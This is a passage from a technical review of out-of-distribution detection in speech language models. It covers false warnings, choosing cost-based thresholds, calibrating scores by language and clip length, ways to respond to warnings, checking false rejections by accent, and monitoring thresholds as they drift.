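Waldendorf and colleagues mainly blame the threshold for the false warnings. They point out that the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many warnings are right across all thresholds, was about 60% on both the parliamentary speech and the calls. However, random guessing would score about 3% on the parliamentary speech and 21% on the calls, because invented text was more common in the calls. A detector that ranked transcripts equally well on both should therefore have scored higher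 on the calls. A new threshold would reduce the false warnings, but the detector's ranking was probably worse on the calls.

The detectors also failed on a new task. Detectors trained on transcription flagged 84% to 90% of the outputs when the models translated speech, although the team had labelled only the worst 5% as invented. Detectors trained on translation worked much better, so a developer would need labelled examples for each task.

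### Speech in unfamiliar languages

There is much less evidence on whether models abstain when the language itself is unfamiliar. Studies of rare languages mostly measure how well models transcribe or understand speech, not whether the models decline to answer.

*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested 28 speech recognisers and general assistants on 50 languages with little training data. Models that list up to a hundred supported languages usually produced text, often in the wrong script, with average character error rates between 50% and 85%. Google's Gemma 4 12B had an error rate of 2.2% on English, Spanish, French and German, but it transcribed Finnish as Arabic or Spanish and wrote Gujarati in the script used for Hindi. Its documentation does not say which languages it supports for speech, so a user could not have known in advance which transcripts to trust.

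*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports a word accuracy of −113% for a Phi model on short Telugu clips. Word accuracy is normally 100% minus the word error rate, so the model must have added more words than the speakers said. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), Qwen models performed close to chance when asked to name the African language in a recording, and their transcripts bore little relation to the speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro did moderately well. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) tested understanding in 81 less common languages. GPT-Audio-mini scored 53.6%, and the best open models that process speech directly scored 30% to 43%.

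Asking the model to name the language first, and continuing only if that language is supported, is risky with short recordings. Fernandes and Choudhary gave commercial models one-second clips and a list of ten Indian languages to choose from. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average F1 score of 52% and GPT-audio had 14%, while a dedicated language identifier scored 24 points higher than Gemini. The list always included the right language, so this test also does not show whether the models would reject an unlisted language.

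Commercial documentation gives developers limited help with unsupported languages. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* states that GPT-Realtime-Translate accepts more than 70 input languages, but developers can't tell from that number what happens when someone speaks another one. According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, developers can specify the input language for transcription, but this helps only if they already know it. In *Supported Languages for Speech to Speech Models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked which languages the conversational voice models support, and another user replied, "As far as I know there is no such list".

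No published study appears to have directly measured how often speech language models decline to answer because they don't know the language being spoken. Researchers could ask the same questions about matched recordings in supported and unsupported languages and count how often the model answers correctly, abstains or invents an answer. They would also need questions that require no knowledge of the language, such as how many people are speaking, to check whether the model abstains when it shouldn't.

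## How should a deployed system set its threshold and act on a warning?

Suppose a voice service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are OOD. Its detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 39.4% of OOD ones, as Bukhsh and Saeed's nearest-neighbour detector did with Spanish keywords. It wrongly rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar requests and catches about 61 of the 100 OOD ones. Only about 11% of its roughly 556 warnings are correct.

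Even with a much better detector, most warnings would be false. A detector that accepts only 2.7% of OOD inputs, the figure for multilingual speech, catches 97 of the 100 and raises 592 warnings, of which 16% are correct. Catching all 100 would raise that to only 17%, because the threshold still rejects 5% of familiar requests, which far outnumber OOD ones. If 10% of requests were OOD, 57% of the first detector's warnings would be correct.

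The 95% setting is mostly a convention. Hofmann and colleagues describe the usual practice of choosing the threshold on familiar examples that the model has not seen. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that familiar data are enough to control the rate of false rejections, but that balancing false rejections against missed detections also requires OOD data. According to *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images missed between 60% and 96% of OOD images in the OpenOOD benchmark.

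Benchmarks also make choosing a threshold look easier than it is. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticizes them for treating each unfamiliar data set as a separate task, for which the threshold may differ. A voice service needs one threshold that works for all unfamiliar inputs, such as coughs, rain and Spanish.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

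Let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, C_FR the cost of a false rejection and C_MD the cost of a missed detection. For an input x, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is unfamiliar:

P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = [π / (1 − π)] · [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)]

Accepting x has an expected cost of C_MD · P(unfamiliar | x), and rejecting it has an expected cost of C_FR · P(familiar | x). The system should reject x when accepting it would cost more. Substituting the odds and taking logarithms gives the rule:

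reject if log [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] > log [(1 − π) · C_FR / (π · C_MD)]

The left side is the log-likelihood ratio for "unfamiliar". (The earlier comparison with the Mahalanobis distance put the known language on top, so its sign was the opposite.)

If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and a missed detection is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is log(0.99 / 0.10), or about 2.3. The system should reject a clip only if it is at least 9.9 times as likely under "unfamiliar" as under "familiar". A clip that is five times as likely has a 4.8% chance of being unfamiliar, so the system should accept it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 4.6.

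The relative harm of the two errors also determines whether a detector is worth using. If a false rejection counts as one unit of harm and a missed detection as ten, the service in the first example incurs 1,000 units without a detector and 889 with it, so the detector is barely worth having. If both errors count as one unit, the total is 100 units without the detector and 534 with it. The 95% setting would then make things worse, though a stricter standard for raising a warning might still make the detector useful.

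These costs are often hard to state. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) notes that they may not share a unit, as with a wrong entry in a medical record and a minute of a caller's time. It proposes instead setting a minimum acceptance rate for familiar inputs and a maximum for OOD inputs. Its best rule also combines the likelihood ratio with the classifier's expected loss, so the system can reject a familiar clip that it would probably get wrong.

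### Why the scores need calibration

A threshold of 2.3 makes sense only if the score is a log-likelihood ratio. Energy scores and nearest-neighbour distances are not log-likelihood ratios, and even a score meant to be one may be too extreme. Calibration corrects this, most simply by multiplying every score by one number and adding another, both fitted to labelled recordings.

AUROC does not show whether a detector needs calibration. If a detector doubles every log-likelihood ratio, a clip with a true value of 1.2 scores 2.4, and a system with a threshold between those values wrongly rejects it. The clips stay in the same order, however, so the AUROC does not change. Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that no strictly increasing change to the scores can alter the EER, and the same reasoning applies to AUROC.

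Ferrer, Castan and colleagues (2022), in *A Discriminative Hierarchical PLDA-based Model for Spoken Language Recognition*, used a measure that detects poor calibration. They calculated the loss from a system's errors at the threshold that decision theory prescribes, then the lowest loss that any threshold could have achieved on the same data. The difference between the two is the loss due to poor calibration.

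They found that calibration can easily fail when the languages are closely related. They built language detectors for 100 languages and scaled the cost so that making the best fixed choice without using the audio gives a cost of 1. On 32-second clips, a standard PLDA system had an average cost of 0.148 when every detector judged every clip. When both the speech and the detectors came from one group of related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Galician, the average cost was 5.89. With the best possible threshold, the cost is never above 1, so poor calibration accounts for at least 4.89 of that. The best system's cost rose from 0.077 to 0.79, and its calibration was also poor within these groups.

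The scores had been calibrated for a mixture in which most detectors were judging speech in a language very different from the one they were built to detect. A developer who enables only three related languages in a 100-language identifier should therefore recalibrate it.

*Calibration Approaches for Language Detection* (McLaren, Ferrer and colleagues, 2017) studies two such mismatches, in which some languages the system was built to recognize never appear in use, or unknown languages appear. The common method, multi-class calibration, adjusts the scores of all the languages together, as if exactly one of them must be right. The paper compares it with methods that treat each language as a separate yes-or-no question, using either one adjustment for all languages or a different one for each.

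These methods were tested on NIST's 2009 data and on 14 languages from BABEL. The single adjustment was less sensitive to the characteristics of the training data. For languages unknown to the system, individual detectors with an explicit model of out-of-set speech worked best. This supports giving unknown languages a class of their own, and suggests that developers should not calibrate that class as though they knew exactly which languages would turn up.

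### One threshold for several languages

Even a well-chosen threshold can fail if scores mean different things in different languages. Suppose a recording is equally likely to be Spanish, Portuguese or some other language. If the system mistakenly doubles the likelihood of Spanish, the probabilities change from 33% each to 50% for Spanish and 25% for each of the other two. No single threshold can correct for this, because the probability for Spanish is too high and the others are too low.

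Brümmer and colleagues objected to pooling scores for this reason. They also found separate thresholds unsatisfactory, because probabilities adjusted individually no longer add up to 100%. Instead, they corrected the log-likelihoods before converting them to probabilities. In this example, subtracting log 2 from the log-likelihood for Spanish corrects all three probabilities.

Brümmer and colleagues checked their calibration by comparing the system's actual C_avg, NIST's average cost, with the value it could have reached with its log-likelihoods rescaled and shifted to suit the test data. They judged the calibration good if the two values were close.

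Yu and colleagues adjusted the scores more simply. They found that the best confidence threshold differed between languages, so they normalised each language's scores by their mean and variance. Adjusting for individual languages requires enough examples of each. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026), which tested detectors of fake speech in 66 languages, used one threshold per detector because a separate threshold for each language would have required labelled data in every language.

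### Short clips

A short clip contains less evidence, so the same score should count for less. Suppose a detector gives each second of speech a familiarity score and averages them. Familiar speech averages 1 and unfamiliar speech averages −1, and the scores for individual seconds vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. For a clip of n seconds with an average score s, the log-likelihood ratio for "unfamiliar" is then

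LLR = −n · s / 2

An average score of −0.5 gives a ratio of 0.75 for a three-second clip and 7.5 for a thirty-second one. With a threshold of 2.3 on the ratio, the system should accept the first clip and reject the second, whereas a fixed threshold on the average score would treat both the same way.

Calibration by length stops the system from being overconfident, but it can't make up for how little evidence a short clip contains. At the threshold of 2.3, this hypothetical detector would miss about 68% of unfamiliar three-second clips and 1% of unfamiliar thirty-second ones. A voice assistant that receives mostly short commands may therefore benefit more from collecting more speech than from further threshold adjustments.

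In real speech, successive seconds aren't independent, because the speaker and microphone stay the same. The evidence therefore grows more slowly than the formula implies. Brümmer and colleagues had used separate systems for clips of about 3, 10 and 30 seconds. In 2009, they replaced these with a single calibration stage that used three versions of each recogniser's scores: unchanged, divided by the square root of the clip's length, and divided by the length. Training determined the weight of each version.

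Clip length can also affect scores more in some languages than in others. In *KU-ISPL Language Recognition System for NIST 2015 i-Vector Machine Learning Challenge* (2016), Arabic needed long clips to score consistently high, so the system modelled score and duration together for each language. *Approaches to multi-domain language recognition* (McLaren, Nandwana and colleagues, 2018) lists calibration by duration among the methods that made a language identifier more robust across different kinds of recording.

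### Responding to a warning

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) distinguish a misunderstanding, in which a system interprets speech wrongly, from a non-understanding, in which it finds no interpretation. A system can always detect a non-understanding but may miss a misunderstanding. A correct OOD warning turns a misunderstanding into a non-understanding, and the system can then respond in several ways.

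| Response | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person to repeat | Passing noise, or a clip that is cut off or very short | An unsupported language will be just as unfamiliar the second time |
| Offer a choice of languages | The speaker's language is supported but the system did not recognise it | The speaker has to understand the menu |
| Route to another model | Another model covers the language or recording conditions | The warning does not show which model to use |
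| Hand over to a person | A wrong answer would be costly | Most handovers may be unnecessary |
| Stay silent | Coughs, rain or a television in the background | A real speaker won't know what went wrong |

Bohus and Rudnicky describe a common sequence in telephone systems. The system apologises and repeats its question after the first failure, gives more help after the second and transfers the caller to a person after the third. This is reasonable when noise caused the failure, but it wastes the time of a caller who speaks an unsupported language. *The effect of interaction language on preferences for communication repair strategies* (Alghamdi et al., 2025), a study of 99 people, found that both native Arabic speakers and non-native English speakers favoured apologies and direct requests to repeat. But people can like being asked to repeat something even when repeating it won't solve the problem.

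Asking the speaker to repeat a request corrects fewer false rejections when the same cause affects both attempts. If the detector wrongly rejects 5% of familiar clips and the two attempts are independent, it will reject both only 0.25% of the time. But if the detector is reacting to the speaker's accent, it will probably reject the second attempt too. A sensible limit is one repeat, followed by a different response.

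A language menu should show each language's name in that language and include a "none of these" option. The list can often be short. *Improving Language Identification for Multilingual Speakers* (2020), which covers systems that switch between single-language recognisers, notes that few people speak more than three languages fluently. If a user has already named two languages, the identifier only has to choose between those two. The system still needs a way to reject speech, in case a guest speaks to the device in a third language.

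Waldendorf and colleagues suggest rerouting problem inputs when a detector predicts that a speech language model is hallucinating. For an unfamiliar language, the service would first need a broader language identifier to choose the right model. A human operator can handle many kinds of problem, but in the first example staff would receive 495 requests wrongly flagged as unfamiliar, along with the 61 that were. The operator also may not speak the caller's language.

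Needless warnings can annoy people as well as waste their time. In *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*, Cuadra, Li and colleagues (2021) had 101 people give tasks to Amazon's Alexa. The researchers controlled whether Alexa made a mistake and whether it then asked if it had got something wrong. The question greatly improved people's ratings after a real mistake but could lower them when there had been none. The benefit of asking once after a real mistake was larger than the harm of asking once needlessly. In the first example, however, there are about eight false warnings for every right one, so the benefit of a right warning would have to be about eight times the harm of a false one for the total benefit to match the total harm.

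The threshold should therefore depend on how the system responds to a warning. If asking someone to repeat a request is a third as bad as refusing it, and would prevent the mistake just as reliably, the threshold falls from 2.3 to 1.2. Repeating the request wouldn't prevent the mistake if the language is unsupported, which is a reason to reserve the lower threshold for noisy or short clips.

### Checking false rejections by accent

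An overall false rejection rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate for some speakers. If 90% of users have a rate of 3% and the other 10% have a rate of 23%, the average is 5%. Accent is an obvious factor to check, since it can move an embedding away from the training data even when the system supports the language.

Bohus and Rudnicky's room-booking system shows how much such differences can affect people. It failed to interpret 13.4% of utterances from native speakers of North American English and 25.2% from other speakers, whom it also misunderstood more often. Native speakers completed 85.2% of their tasks, compared with 44.1% for the others. The recogniser was much weaker than today's and only 12 participants were non-native speakers, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice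 Assistants* reports that being misunderstood can be dangerous as well as irritating for people without a standard American accent.

A developer can check for this in four steps:

1. Collect speech in the supported languages from people with each accent, using the devices that customers use. None of these people should appear in the training data.
2. Run the detector at its actual threshold and calculate the false rejection rate for each group, with short and long clips counted separately.
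3. Send the rejected clips through the recogniser or identifier anyway, to see how many right answers the detector blocked.
4. Calculate the uncertainty of each rate from the number of speakers as well as the number of clips.

If the true rate is 5%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 200 independent clips and about 1 point with 2,000. Ten clips from each of 20 speakers give less information than 200 clips from different speakers, because someone whose accent triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again.

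Usage logs can't replace this test because they don't show who gave up after a rejection and seldom record accents. If one group has a high rate, adding its speech to the training data is usually a better remedy than giving it a separate threshold, which would require the system to guess each caller's accent first.

Separate calibration can also overfit. *The HCCL System for the NIST SRE21* (2022) tested it in speaker recognition, using each speaker's estimated language and gender, among other things. The calibration worked much less well on the final test than in development. The paper attributes this to too many adjustable parameters and too few recordings of men. Removing the gender adjustment improved calibration.

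### When a threshold goes out of date

A threshold that suits a service at launch may not suit it a year later. Zhou and Wang's fake-speech detector had an EER of 0.21% on one collection, but at the same threshold it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in a second collection, while accepting only 0.3% of the fakes. A threshold chosen for the second collection would have made both error rates 11.2%. The detector was worse at ranking recordings in the second collection, but most of the false rejections came from the old threshold.

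The false rejection rate can also drift when the mix of languages changes, even if each language sounds the same as before. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that one threshold produces different false rejection rates for different classes. If a detector wrongly rejects 2% of English clips and 8% of Tamil ones, the overall rate is 5% when the two languages are equally common and 6.8% when Tamil makes up 80% of requests.

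The share of requests that trigger a warning is easy to monitor because it needs no labels. In the first example it is 5.6%. It would rise to 6.7% if OOD requests became three times as common, and to 10.5% if a new phone model doubled the false rejection rate. When the share rises, someone has to listen to a sample of the rejected clips to find out why. More unfamiliar languages would call for a wider choice of models, whereas a new phone would call for recalibration or retraining.

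Automatic recalibration can help, but it is risky when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. Zhou and Wang tested a method that assumes the highest-scoring quarter of new recordings is genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter is fake, then refits the scores. It reduced the share of genuine speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3% on the second collection. On a third, where 96% of the recordings were fake, both quarters were mostly fakes, and the refitted detector accepted every recording. In a service where 1% of requests are OOD, the lowest-scoring quarter would be almost entirely ordinary speech, so the method would train the detector to reject ordinary speech.

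Human labels are safer. *Taming False Positives* proposes asking experts to label some inputs during use and updating the threshold from their answers, so that the share of OOD inputs that are accepted stays below a chosen limit. The sample has to include accepted inputs, because that is where the missed detections are. Missed detections are rare, however. In the first example, about 39 of the 9,444 accepted requests are OOD, so a reviewer who listened to 1,000 of them at random would find about four. It is a better use of the reviewer's time to sample more heavily from accepted inputs near the threshold and correct for this when estimating the overall rate. Even then, an average over natural inputs gives no assurance that the system will detect inputs someone has designed to look familiar.
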